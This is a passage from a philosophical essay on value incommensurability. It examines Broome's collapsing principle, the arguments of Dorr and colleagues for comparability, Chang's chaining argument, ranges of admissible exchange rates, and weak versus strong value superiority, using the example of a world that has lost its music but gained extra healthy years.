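Hardly anyone denies that "better" is somewhat vague. Broome (1997) argued in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* that even this much vagueness leaves no room for strict incommensurability.

One of his examples is a government that has to decide whether to preserve a stretch of rainforest or open it up for commercial exploitation. If the economic benefits would be enormous, let us suppose, exploitation is better. If they would be tiny, preservation is better. In between there may be a range of benefits for which neither policy seems better. Broome's argument about this middle range goes roughly as follows:

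1. Suppose that the two policies are strictly incommensurable throughout the middle range. Then it is false that exploitation is better and false that preservation is better.
2. The top of the range should be vague, since it is hard to believe that there is an exact sum of money at which exploitation suddenly becomes better.
3. Take a sum in this vague region. It is false that preservation is better, because the sum is either inside the range, where neither policy is better, or above it, where exploitation is.
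4. But it isn't false that exploitation is better. It is neither true nor false.
5. If it is false that one thing is better than another, and not false that the other is better than it, then the other is better. Broome calls this the collapsing principle.
6. So exploitation *is* better at this sum, which contradicts step 4.

If the argument works, strict incommensurability requires perfectly sharp boundaries. Broome found such boundaries hard to believe in and concluded that what looks like incommensurability is vagueness throughout.

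The argument depends on the collapsing principle. Broome defended it with the example of choosing a name for a new suburb of Canberra, where suburbs are named after great Australians. If it is false that Wye was a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, we should obviously name the suburb after Exe. Broome thought this could be obvious only if Exe really was greater.

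Luke Elson gives a counterexample in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. He says he prefers to take holidays in large countries, but doesn't care how large they are as long as they count as large. Suppose Ireland, France and China would suit him equally well apart from their size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case.

It is then false that Ireland is a better destination for Elson than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is better. But given what Elson cares about, France can be better than Ireland only if France is large. By the same reasoning, China is better than France, which is possible only if France is not large. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction just because France is a borderline case of a large country.

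Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, replies that France might be better than Ireland merely because it is borderline large, in which case there is no contradiction. Gustafsson still finds the collapsing principle implausible. Broome now accepts Elson's counterexample. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he explains that on any sharpening of "large" that excludes France, France is no better for Elson than Ireland, so it can't be definitely better.

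Elson's example also suggests what is wrong with the argument about Canberra. If you were booking a holiday for Elson, you should choose France over Ireland, because France can't be the worse choice and might count as the better one. That is a good reason to choose France even if it isn't true that France is better. Similarly, we can have a good reason to name the suburb after Exe even if it isn't true that Exe was greater.

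*A more plausible collapsing principle* (Herlitz and Andersson, 2018) proposes a weaker version of the principle, on which the thing with the advantage must be better or equally good. This avoids the counterexample and, according to Broome, would still rule out strict incommensurability. But Broome sees little reason to believe it if the original is false.

Broome now relies more on the observation that exploitation seems to get closer to being the better policy as the economic benefits of clearing the rainforest increase. Vagueness explains this easily, because each increase makes exploitation better on more sharpenings. This is harder to explain if the policies are strictly incommensurable, because the claim that exploitation is better is then just as false at the top of the range as at the bottom.

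This matches how people often think about compensation, since a larger benefit seems to make up for more of a loss even when it doesn't make up for all of it. Broome admits that this isn't conclusive, because someone who believes in strict incommensurability could explain the gradual change differently.

One can reject Broome's original argument and still accept his conclusion. Elson, who provided the counterexample, argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability without the collapsing principle. Rabinowicz, by contrast, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability. His *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) describes a formal model of value that allows both.

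### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject strict incommensurability. They argue that if two things are both good to some degree, one must be at least as good as the other. They think the same is true of health, beauty, humour and anything else that comes in degrees. Their evidence is the way people ordinarily reason with words like "better".

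If papers can be incommensurable, Taylor's paper might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's isn't better. So if someone tells you that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it would be natural, but mistaken, to infer that Kyle's is better.

The same inference may explain why people move so easily from "nothing has made up for this loss" to "things are now worse". Saying that the extra years haven't made up for the loss of music means that the quiet world isn't as good as the musical one. If Dorr and colleagues are right, it follows that the musical world is better, and that any loss that hasn't been compensated is a change for the worse.

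But the inference also runs in the other direction. If the musical world isn't as good as the quiet one, then the quiet world is better. Someone who finds the two worlds hard to rank will be inclined to say that neither is as good as the other, and the two inferences then imply that each world is better than the other, which is a contradiction. So anyone who accepts this reasoning needs an independent reason to say that the quiet world is the one that isn't as good.

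Their other main argument starts from the observation that if one thing is good and another isn't, the good one is better. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara must be healthier than Sam. They then imagine a long row of clarinet careers, from very good to poor, each paying $10 a year less than the one before. If Raz's example works at all, it should work anywhere in the row, so for any two neighbouring careers, there should be a legal career incommensurable with both.

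Somewhere in the row, a good career is next to one that isn't good. The legal career that is supposed to be incommensurable with both can be ranked against at least one of them. If it is good, it is better than the neighbour that isn't, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the neighbour that is.

Someone could reply that incommensurability happens to disappear at the point where careers stop being good. But Dorr and colleagues point out that the same problem arises where careers stop being *very* good, *extremely* good, and so on. Incommensurability would have to disappear in so many places that little of it would be left.

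Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) responds to this argument. One way to resist it is to deny that a good thing is always better than one that isn't good. Suppose a good career is one at least as good as some benchmark, such as a secure job as a teacher. A musical career incommensurable with this job is not at least as good as it, so it isn't a good career by this standard. A slightly better teaching job is a good career, but it may still not be better than the musical one, just as Raz's lawyer with a pay rise is not better off than the clarinettist.

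Dorr and colleagues would ask why the inference about Kara and Sam seems so obviously valid if it can fail. They don't think it is enough to answer that it usually works, since many inferences usually work without seeming valid. This challenge is fair, but people learned to use "better" mostly by making much easier comparisons than the one between our two worlds, so their habits of reasoning are weaker evidence about hard cases.

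Dorr and colleagues also don't claim we can always tell which thing is better. They think apparent examples of incommensurability are just borderline cases of vague words. This puts them close to Broome in practice, because they too can say it is indeterminate whether the quiet world is better than the musical one.

No argument so far settles which explanation is right. Vagueness is the simpler explanation, since we already know that "better" is vague and may not need another one. That is a reason to try vagueness first, but it doesn't show that vagueness explains every case. It is therefore safer to judge a loss using only conclusions that hold whichever explanation is correct.

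### Neither made up for nor worse

If the quiet world and the musical world are incommensurable, neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good. The quiet world is therefore not worse than the musical one, but it is not at least as good either, so its extra years have not compensated for the loss of music.

Incommensurability therefore rules out both the claim that losing music was a disaster and the claim that the extra years have made up for it. If the loss was a disaster, the quiet world must be *much* worse than the musical one, and it can't be much worse if it isn't worse at all. The fact that music can't be weighed against years of life doesn't show that the loss is terrible or that no harm has been done.

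How far this result holds depends on which of the four explanations is correct:

| Explanation | Do the extra years compensate for the loss? | Is the quiet world worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No | No |
| Parity | No | No |
| Vagueness | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Ignorance | There is an answer, but we don't know it | There is an answer, but we don't know it |

The test gives the same results under Raz's incomparability and Chang's parity, so we don't need to decide between them here. The difference matters more to someone who has to choose. Chang thinks a choice between worlds that are on a par can still be justified, partly by what the person commits themselves to.

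If vagueness is the explanation, we can no longer say that the quiet world is not worse, only that it isn't *definitely* worse. It may be much worse on sharpenings that give music a great deal of weight, and it is better on others. So it would be wrong to assert that the loss was a disaster, but it may also be wrong to deny it. Since each sharpening ranks the two outcomes, it is definitely true that either the extra years compensate for the loss or the quiet world is worse, even though neither half of that claim is definitely true. On Raz's and Chang's views, the whole claim is false.

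Ignorance leaves the most room for worry. One of the two verdicts is correct, and for all we know it is that the world has lost something far more valuable than it gained. That is a good reason to be careful and, where possible, to find out more. It isn't a reason to believe the worst, because for all we know the gain was far greater than the loss. (If vagueness is the explanation, further research may not help, since there may be nothing left to discover.)

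Whatever the explanation, a positive result doesn't justify saying that the loss has been compensated or that it has made things worse. Someone who believes a future without music would be a disaster needs to show that it ranks below the alternative, and a positive result is evidence against such a clear ranking.

However, this result applies only to the two outcomes we compared. The quiet world is still worse than a world with both the music and the ten extra years. If researchers could have found the same treatments without the virus, people missed out on that better world, and they have a straightforward reason to think things went badly. We have to say what would have happened otherwise before we call a loss a disaster or deny that it was one.

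## Adding more of the remaining goods

Ten extra years of healthy life may leave the quiet world neither better nor worse than the musical one. But the virus might have prompted research that gave everyone fifty extra years, or five hundred. Step 3 of the argument for fragility is the claim that *no amount* of the other goods would make up for the missing one. To test it, we have to increase the other goods and see whether the ranking changes, not just compare two outcomes.

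### Plenty of one good against a trace of another

Chang's example of Mozart and Talentlessi, the invented bad painter, is part of a more general argument. Chang calls something a *notable* bearer of a value if it is an exceptionally fine example of that value, and a *nominal* bearer if it is an exceptionally poor one. Mozart and Michelangelo are notable bearers of creativity, and Talentlessi is a nominal one. A notable bearer is better than a nominal one by definition. So even if two kinds of thing seem too different to compare, we can usually find a very good example of one that ranks above a very bad example of the other.

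We can do the same with music and health. Imagine a world without the virus or the extra years, where the only music is one tune that somebody whistles badly once a century. The quiet world, where everyone lives ten years longer, is surely better than the whistler's world, even though it lacks a good that the whistler's world has.

So a large amount of one good can outweigh a tiny amount of another, and a difference in kind doesn't by itself prevent this. Someone who thinks that any amount of music outranks any amount of health will disagree, but that view needs its own argument. The example of one badly whistled tune doesn't show whether the same holds for much larger losses, such as a virus destroying music as we know it.

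Chang also describes a case in which a real advantage is outweighed by a bigger one. Commuting by train is more relaxing than driving in one respect, because passengers don't have to worry about traffic. But if the trains are very unreliable, driving is clearly more relaxing overall. A pluralist could reply that both advantages contribute to the same good, relaxation, whereas music and health are separate basic goods and so are harder to weigh against each other.

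### From the bad painter to Michelangelo

Chang has another argument, which is meant to extend comparability from the bad painter to the great one. It is known as the chaining argument. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is much more creative.
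3. A chain of possible artists leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each is slightly better than the one before in a single respect.
4. Such a small difference can't make two things incomparable if they were comparable before.
5. So Mozart is comparable with every artist in the chain, including Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must stand in a fourth one, which is parity.

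Even if this argument works, it shows only that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, not that Mozart is better. Chang thinks they are on a par, which is another way of being comparable.

The same is true of lost goods. We could add a little more music to the whistler's world, again and again, until it became the musical world. If the chaining argument is sound, the quiet world is comparable with every world in this sequence. It is better than the whistler's world, but it may be on a par with the musical world, or worse than it. The argument therefore doesn't show that an abundance of other goods compensates for losing a notable amount of music.

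It may not even show that the two are comparable. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that important things can change along the chain. Take three careers, with marks out of ten:

| Career | Salary | Working environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Career C is worse than B in both respects, so we can rank them without weighing salary against environment. If we raise C's salary one point at a time, it eventually becomes A. But once the salary passes 5, the career pays better than B and still has a worse environment. Ranking the two then requires weighing salary against environment, and people disagree about whether we can do that.

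Chang later restricted the principle in step 4 to comparisons that already involve a trade-off. Boot replies that the trade-off might be trivial. Suppose C paid a few cents more than B. B would still be the better career, but only because it is reasonable to ignore a few cents. Boot argues that we can't infer from such a case that we can also compare careers when the difference in salary is large, and calls this inference the "insignificant amount fallacy". If C's salary were higher by enough to matter, Boot doubts that choosing C would be irrational, so we would no longer have a clear ranking to start from.

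The whistler example has the same problem. Perhaps we rank the quiet world higher because one bad tune is negligible. In that case the ranking is correct, but we can learn very little from it about how to weigh health against a substantial amount of music.

Elson objects that the chaining argument looks like the sorites, a well-known fallacy. Someone with £1 isn't rich, and one more pound can't make a person rich, so it seems to follow that nobody with a million pounds is rich. The second premise is tempting only because "rich" has no sharp boundary.

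Perhaps "comparable with Mozart" has no sharp boundary either. There could then be artists at the top of the chain who are definitely incomparable with Mozart, even though no single improvement marks the point where incomparability begins. If the boundary is sharp, step 4 is false, because one small improvement does make the difference. To defend step 4, Chang would first have to show that there is no such boundary, and the chain would add nothing to that defence. Elson says this doesn't prove that parity is impossible.

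Andersson argues in *How It All Relates* (2017) that even without vagueness, step 4 assumes what Chang is trying to prove. Mozart is obviously comparable with himself. If we can break down any difference into small ones, we can get from Mozart to Michelangelo by small steps, and step 4 then implies that they are comparable, without any need for Talentlessi. By the same reasoning, nearly everything is comparable with nearly everything else, which a believer in incomparability would not grant as a premise.

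Andersson also describes a case in which a small difference does matter. Suppose one distribution of well-being counts as better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. A distribution that is better for John and the same for everyone else is better than the original. If we now make Jane very slightly worse off, the rule no longer ranks the two. Chang accepts exceptions for comparisons that follow a rule like this one, but Andersson thinks they should make us less confident in the principle elsewhere. (Andersson isn't defending incomparability, and thinks that apparent examples of it are due to vagueness or ignorance.)

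These objections seem strong enough that we shouldn't rely on the chaining argument. But whether or not it succeeds, we still don't know if more extra years would make the quiet world better than the musical one. Someone who believes in incomparability can still think they would. Boot cites Raz's point that two quantities of different goods may be incomparable, while a larger quantity of the first would be better than the original quantity of the second. Donald Regan illustrated this with two kinds of life. A highly successful life of one kind might be better than a modestly successful life of the other, even if modestly successful lives of the two kinds had no ranking.

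### A range of exchange rates

One way to make this idea precise is to suppose that there is no single correct exchange rate between two goods, but a range of admissible ones. Suppose that one unit of the missing good is worth between 2 and 50 units of the rest. In our example, a unit of music could be all the music that a person enjoys in a lifetime, and a unit of the rest could be one extra healthy year. (The numbers are invented.)

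Each admissible rate gives a ranking. At a rate of 20, for instance, the quiet world is better than the musical one if its people get more than 20 extra years, and worse if they get fewer. One world is better than the other overall only if it is better at *every* admissible rate. Three versions of the quiet world then compare with the musical world as follows:

| Extra years in the quiet world | At a rate of 2 | At a rate of 50 | Overall |
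|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| 10 | Better | Worse | Incommensurable |
| 60 | Better | Better | Better |

The quiet world is worse than the musical world if the extra is less than 2 years, incommensurable with it if the extra is between 2 and 50 years, and better if the extra is more than 50 years.

The middle zone passes the small-improvement test. Suppose we raise the extra from 10 years to 11. The new quiet world is better than the old one at every rate, but it still isn't better than the musical world, because it is worse at any rate above 11. So the original two worlds weren't equally good. Any point between 2 and 50 allows some improvement that stays inside the zone, though near the top it must be smaller, since going from 49.5 years to 50.5 would make the quiet world better.

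*Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) gives an account that we can use to explain what makes an exchange rate admissible. It belongs to a tradition going back at least to the philosopher Franz Brentano, on which something is valuable if it is fitting to have a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire or admiration. For "better", the relevant attitude is preference, which Rabinowicz treats as a disposition to choose one thing over another. He takes from Joshua Gert the idea that rationality requires some preferences and merely permits others, and uses it to define how two things compare. One is better if preferring it is required, and they are on a par if either preference is permitted. They are equally good if someone familiar with both is rationally required to be indifferent between them, and incomparable if that person is not permitted to prefer either or to be indifferent.

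On this account, the admissible rates are those a reasonable person could use. If the quiet world offers ten extra years, someone who thinks music is worth five years will prefer it, and someone who thinks music is worth thirty will prefer the musical world. Neither is mistaken, so the worlds are on a par. But if the quiet world offers sixty extra years, preferring the musical world is a mistake.

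The account also covers the end points. At exactly 50 extra years, it is permissible to prefer the quiet world or to be indifferent, but not to prefer the musical world. Rabinowicz would say that the quiet world is *at least as good* as the musical one, although neither better nor equally good. So 50 extra years already compensate for the loss, and any more make the quiet world better.

We have to apply the same rate to both worlds when we compare them. Gert instead gave each item its own range of permissible strengths of preference, and counted one item as better only if its whole range was above the other's. Suppose that people in the musical world live for 80 years, and that each life, with the music included, is worth between 82 and 130 years. If everyone gets one more year, the range becomes 83 to 131, which overlaps with the first range, so Gert's rule implies that the extra year is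 no improvement. If we use the same rate for both worlds, the world with the extra year is always better by one year.

Rabinowicz uses two holidays to show that the problem is general. A trip to Australia with a $100 bonus is better than the same trip without it, and likewise for a trip to South Africa. But neither trip with the bonus need be better than the other trip without it. Gert's rule can't allow this. Suppose the range for the plain Australia trip has the higher top. The range for Australia with the bonus must be entirely above the range for plain Australia, so it is also entirely above the range for plain South Africa, and the same argument applies if South Africa's range has the higher top. Rabinowicz therefore starts from permissible rankings of all the options together instead of giving each option a separate range.

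Rabinowicz's account allows permissible rankings that don't use exchange rates, or even numbers. A permissible ranking may also leave some pairs of things unranked, and two things are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves them unranked relative to each other. The model with exchange rates is a simple special case in which every ranking is complete.

Broome and others who think incommensurability is really vagueness can use the same model by treating each rate as one way of making "better" precise. It would then be *indeterminate* whether ten extra years make the quiet world better. But on both views, one extra year leaves it worse and sixty make it better.

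### Changing the range

In this example, enough of the other goods compensates for the lost one because we chose 50 as the upper end of the range. Other ranges give different results.

Suppose that every finite rate from 2 upwards is admissible. However many extra years we add, the quiet world is worse at some higher admissible rate. With a million extra years, for example, it is worse at a rate of two million. So the extra years never compensate for the loss of music. But with more than 2 extra years, the quiet world isn't worse overall, because it is better at the lowest rates. In this case step 3 of the argument for fragility is true, but a future without music need not be worse than one with it.

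The range might also widen as the extra years accumulate, perhaps because the thousandth extra year adds less to a life than the first and reasonable people disagree about how much less. On the strictest admissible view, music might then be worth 50 years plus half of the extra years. With 60 extra years, the quiet world falls short, because it would need more than 80 to be better. With 100 it draws level. With 200 it exceeds the 150 it needs, so extra years can still compensate for the loss of music, though it takes more of them than before.

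If music is instead worth 50 years plus all the extra years, the quiet world can never catch up. With 60 extra years it needs 110, and with 1,000 it needs 1,050. Each additional year still improves the quiet world, but on this view the total value of the extra years approaches the value of the music without reaching it. So knowing that the range widens isn't enough to tell whether the quiet world can catch up. We also need to know whether the upper end rises more slowly than the number of extra years.

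Finally, suppose that the only admissible rate is infinite. One good then outranks any amount of the other, so the quiet world is worse however many years we add. This is no longer incommensurability, because the musical world is definitely better.

A single infinite rate differs from a range of rates with no upper limit. In an unlimited range, each admissible rate is finite, so at each rate some number of extra years would be enough, though no number would be enough at all of them. If the only admissible rate is infinite, no number of extra years would be enough.

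The different ranges can be compared side by side:

| Admissible rates | Extra needed for the quiet world not to be worse | Extra needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 50 | 2 years | 50 years |
| 2 upwards, with no limit | 2 years | No amount is enough |
| 2 to 50 plus half the extra | 2 years | 100 years |
| 2 to 50 plus the whole extra | 2 years | No amount is enough |
| Infinite only | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

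In the first four rows, some quantities of extra years make the two worlds incommensurable. Adding more years eventually compensates for the lost good in two of those rows, but never does in the other two. So incommensurability alone doesn't settle whether an abundance of other goods can make up for a missing one, which depends on the upper end of the range of incommensurable quantities.

The lower end determines when the quiet world stops being worse, so anyone who wants to show that losing a good would be a disaster has to argue that even the *lowest* admissible rate is very high. Showing that a reasonable person could value music enormously isn't enough if another reasonable person could value it much less.

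In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang interprets Parfit's idea that comparisons can be imprecise to mean that the difference in value between two things can have a size even if no unit measures it. For example, achieving a lifelong goal does much more for someone's life than a gourmet meal, but it would be silly to say that it does 6.4 times as much. So the lack of a precise rate doesn't mean that every rate is admissible. We may be unable to say whether music is worth ten years or thirty, and still be sure that it is worth more than an afternoon.

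Chang's description of parity also suggests that ranges have limits. Things on a par are typically very different but "in the same neighbourhood" of value, like Mozart and Michelangelo, who are both creative geniuses. If the quiet world keeps getting substantially better, we would expect it to leave the musical world's neighbourhood eventually. Someone who thinks the range has no upper limit has to say that the quiet world stays on a par with the musical world whether it gains ten extra years or ten million.

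That is possible, since the value of extra years might level off, and Chang says only that parity is *typically* like this. But her point does mean that someone who claims no amount would be enough needs a specific reason, beyond the difficulty of choosing between moderate amounts.

We also shouldn't assume that more of a good is always better. As Chang points out, people can be too friendly. If extra years eventually became tedious, adding more of them would stop improving the quiet world. Their failure to compensate for the loss of music would then be due to the tedium of very long lives, and wouldn't show how important music is.

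### From a trace to nothing

We usually experience having more or less of a good, not losing it altogether, so we might try to estimate what all music is worth by asking what some of it is worth. Suppose that losing half of the world's music would be as bad as each person losing between 1 and 25 healthy years. If the second half is worth the same as the first, losing all of it would be as bad as each person losing between 2 and 50 years, which is the range we started with.

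On this way of counting, going from a trace of music to none is a small loss, since the last hundredth of the music is worth between a fiftieth of a year and half a year. So if the other goods can comfortably outweigh a fall from plenty of music to a trace, they can almost certainly outweigh the loss of all of it.

But the last half may be worth more than the first. Someone who can hear only one concert a year would probably miss it more than a regular concertgoer would miss one concert out of fifty. In an extreme version of this idea, *each* halving of the remaining music is as bad as losing between 1 and 25 years of life. After ten halvings, about a thousandth of the music is left and the total loss is equivalent to between 10 and 250 years, so 300 extra years would make up for it. But as the music approaches zero, the number of halvings grows without limit, and so does the loss. No number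 of extra years could then compensate for losing all the music, even though enough of them could compensate for losing all but a trace.

So we can't just extend a judgement about partial losses to a total one. The chaining argument doesn't help either. Boot reports that Chang requires a small improvement not to bring in a value that was missing before, and adding the first trace of music to a silent world brings one in. Talentlessi has the same creative qualities as Michelangelo, only to a very low degree, so a painter with none of them would be a different case.

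Andersson makes a related point about the principle behind the chaining argument. If a small change of one kind can cause a change of another kind, it is hard to see why it couldn't also affect whether two things are comparable. Losing the last music might have such effects. For example, a single surviving singer could teach others and restart a musical tradition, whereas a world with no music might never rediscover it.

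This is a good reason to protect the last singer, but it is mostly a reason about what could happen later. If we specify that the tradition will never revive, and that there will only ever be one bad tune a century, much of the difference disappears. What remains might be the value of having at least a little of every good. That could be important, but it would be one more good to weigh against the others, and we would still need to ask how much of them it was worth. (The last trace would matter much more if other goods depended on it for their own value, which is a question about how goods combine.)

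We can test whether total absence is special by comparing three worlds: one with plenty of music, one with a trace, and one with none. If the big drop in value seems to come between plenty and a trace, what matters is mainly having enough of the good. If it comes between a trace and none, total absence is special. For music, a big drop between plenty and a trace seems much more plausible, because it is hard to believe that losing the whistler's tune would be worse than losing all the symphonies, songs and dances before it.

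The same seems true of novelty. Suppose Yudkowsky's civilisation, which replays one superb experience forever, had a slightly different experience once every million years. People who find the original future worthless would probably not think much better of this one, even though it has a trace of novelty. They seem to object to any future with far too little novelty, not only to one with none.

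## Checking whether one good outranks any amount of another

Someone may think no number of extra healthy years could make up for the loss of music simply because music is a higher good than health. On this view, comparing the two isn't hard, because music outweighs any number of extra years.

Philosophers have long made claims like this. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, trace them back at least to Francis Hutcheson, who thought in the eighteenth century that a short period of virtue was worth far more than the most lasting sensual pleasure. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that virtue belongs to a higher order of value, one that starts above anything pleasure can reach. According to John Stuart Mill, one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other that they could enjoy. (Strictly, this is a little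 weaker than "any amount", because people can enjoy only so much.)

### Any amount, or only enough

Claims that one good outranks any amount of another come in two strengths. One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other, however large. James Griffin called this "trumping". One good is *weakly superior* to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. This is one form of what Griffin called "discontinuity".

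Ross's claim about virtue is the strong kind because it puts even the slightest virtue above a lifetime of pleasure. Griffin found the weak kind more plausible. For example, he thought that fifty years of life at a very high level, with satisfying relationships, great beauty and real accomplishments, outranked any number of years that were only just worth living. It doesn't follow that one afternoon at that high level would outrank a million years that were only just worth living.

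Derek Parfit imagined a similar choice. In the Century of Ecstasy, he would live for another hundred years, all of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he would live forever, but the only good things in his life would be muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought the Century would be better for him, even though every day of the Drab Eternity would have some value.

Most everyday goods don't seem to work like this. If you would rather spend a week in Stockholm than a week in Copenhagen, a travel agent can probably change your mind by adding more days in Copenhagen. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this the Archimedean property, which means that for any amount of one good, some amount of the other is at least as good. The name comes from the fact that any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number if you add it to itself enough times. Both kinds of superiority are exceptions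 to the Archimedean property.

An invented example shows how weak superiority can hold without strong superiority. Suppose each unit of A adds 0.6 to the value of a world. The first unit of B adds 0.5, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before, so n units of B add 1 − 2^(−n). A world's value is the sum of what its As and Bs contribute.

| What the world contains | Value |
|---|---|
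| One A | 0.6 |
| Two As | 1.2 |
| One B | 0.5 |
| Two Bs | 0.75 |
| Four Bs | 0.94 |
| Any number of Bs | Less than 1 |

Two Bs are better than one A, so A is not strongly superior to B. But two As are better than any number of Bs, so A is weakly superior.

Some philosophers distrust all judgements about "any number". Knutsson (2016) reports that Alastair Norcross and John Broome, among others, think our intuitions about very large quantities are unreliable. Nobody can picture a trillion years of muzak, so when we try, we may just be picturing a long time. Parfit answered that we can understand the claim that no number would be enough even if we can't imagine the numbers. That is true, but understanding a claim is not a reason to believe it, so his answer doesn't show that our intuitions are reliable.

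### A ranking, not a failure to rank

Griffin counted trumping and discontinuity as kinds of incommensurability, but both are rankings, so neither is incommensurability in the sense used here. Someone who can't rank the quiet world and the musical world therefore has some evidence against the claim that this much music outranks any number of extra years.

Superiority is even compatible with exact measurement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In the example above, two As are better than a thousand Bs by just over 0.2.

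A pluralist who has argued only that goods are irreducible, or that some outcomes have no ranking, has not argued that any good is superior to another. Even an unlimited range of exchange rates didn't make music superior, because with enough extra years the quiet world was not worse.

Someone can believe in superiority without being a pluralist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a hedonist who thinks that pleasures differ only in intensity and duration. This hedonist can still think that a century of intense pleasure is better than any number of years of mild pleasure, as long as each extra year of mild pleasure adds less value than the one before.

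### Small steps down

Griffin noticed a difficulty with the fifty good years. Suppose they include the best paintings by Rembrandt, Vermeer and de Hooch. Fifty-five years without those three, but with the rest of the Dutch school, might be better still. Sixty years with none of the Dutch school, but plenty of its nineteenth-century revival, might be better again. If we go on like this, we seem bound to conclude that a vast number of years with nothing but kitsch would be better than the original fifty.

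In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if the first good in a sequence like this is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the sequence must be weakly superior to the next one. They assume that "at least as good as" is complete, meaning that we can rank any two things, and transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

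The proof is short. Take three kinds of painting, fine, middling and poor, and suppose that ten fine paintings are better than any number of poor ones. There are two possibilities:

- Ten fine paintings are also better than any number of middling ones. Then fine paintings are weakly superior to middling ones.
- Some number of middling paintings, say a hundred, is at least as good as the ten fine ones. Since the ten fine ones are better than any number of poor ones, so are the hundred middling ones. Then middling paintings are weakly superior to poor ones.

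Either way, weak superiority holds between two neighbours. We can apply the same reasoning to a sequence of any length, one painting at a time.

With strong superiority, by contrast, the first item in a sequence can outrank any amount of the last even though no item outranks any amount of the next. For example, a sequence might consist of a pair of As, a single A and a single B, in that order. The pair is better than any number of Bs, but three single As are better than the pair, and two Bs are better than a single A.

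The philosopher Jesper Ryberg had argued that this was impossible. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think he mistakenly assumed that a good can outrank any amount of another only if it is infinitely better. An infinite gap can't be crossed in a few finite steps. But the pair of As is worth only 1.2 and a B is worth 0.5, so the gap is finite. Adding more Bs never closes it because their total value levels off.

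*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) gives examples of the same pattern with bad things. For example, one might think that enough stubbed toes would be worse than torture by a single method, however long it lasted, but that three methods used together cause unbearable suffering, which is worse than any number of stubbed toes.

### Why weak superiority tends to collapse

Griffin wanted to claim that enough of a higher good outranks any amount of a lesser one, without claiming that even a trace of the higher good does. He thought this could be true even if each additional unit of the lesser good were worth as much as the last.

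Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows that this combination is impossible if values add up in the ordinary way. The proof relies on Independence, the condition that one thing is at least as good as another if and only if replacing the second with the first, in any whole, gives a whole that is at least as good. Weight works similarly. If a brick is at least as heavy as a book, replacing the book with the brick never makes a box lighter, whatever else it holds. Jensen proves that, given Independence, any good that is weakly superior to another is also strongly superior to it.

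Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves the same result from half of this condition. Weak Independence requires only that if one thing is at least as good as another, swapping it in gives a whole that is at least as good. It drops the requirement in the other direction. Like Jensen, Cato assumes completeness and transitivity. The proof starts by supposing that A is weakly but not strongly superior to B, and derives a contradiction:

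1. Since A is weakly superior, there is a number m such that m As are better than any number of Bs.
2. Since A is not strongly superior, there is a number k such that one A is not better than k Bs. By completeness, k Bs are at least as good as one A.
3. Take two As and swap one of them for k Bs. By Weak Independence, the k Bs and the remaining A are at least as good as the two As.
4. Now swap the remaining A for another k Bs. By Weak Independence, 2k Bs are at least as good as k Bs and one A.
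5. By transitivity, 2k Bs are at least as good as two As.
6. We can repeat this with three As, then four, and so on. Eventually we find that m times k Bs are at least as good as m As.
7. But according to step 1, m As are better than any number of Bs.

In our example, A is weakly but not strongly superior to B, so Weak Independence must fail somewhere. Two Bs (0.75) are better than one A (0.6), and two As (1.2) are better than any number of Bs, so m and k are both 2. Step 3 holds, because two Bs and an A are worth 1.35, which is more than 1.2. Step 4 fails, because it requires four Bs (0.94) to be at least as good as two Bs and an A (1.35). The first two Bs are worth more than an A, but the next two add only 0.19. Whether it is good to swap an A for two Bs therefore depends on how many Bs there are already, which Weak Independence rules out.

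Anyone who believes in superiority, and also thinks that we can rank any two outcomes, must therefore either reject Weak Independence or accept that the higher good is strongly superior. Suppose they accept strong superiority, and we divide all the music in the world into a million equal parts. If the million parts together outrank any number of healthy years, then a single part does too. This is hard to reconcile with our earlier judgement that ten more years of life for everyone outweigh one badly whistled tune a century.

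Or they can give up Weak Independence and keep weak superiority. Jensen shows that if ordinary numbers can represent the ranking, the total value of the lesser good must then level off. Since m As have some finite value, and no number of Bs reaches it, that value is a ceiling for the Bs. This isn't absurd, since with many things, each extra one adds less value the more we have. But it changes what the claim of superiority is about. If no number of potatoes is as good as a century of ecstasy, this may be mostly because the millionth potato adds almost no value.

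People who believe in incommensurability have another way to avoid this result, because they already reject completeness. Cato leaves this possibility for future work, but a simple rule shows that it can work. Suppose that one world is better than another if it has at least two more As, or if it has at least as much of both goods and more of one of them. If neither of two different worlds is better by this rule, they are incommensurable. Then two As are better than any number of Bs, one A is incommensurable with any number of Bs, and Weak Independence holds, because the rule depends only on the differences between the worlds. The proof fails at step 2, because even when one A is not better than k Bs, the k Bs need not be at least as good as the A.

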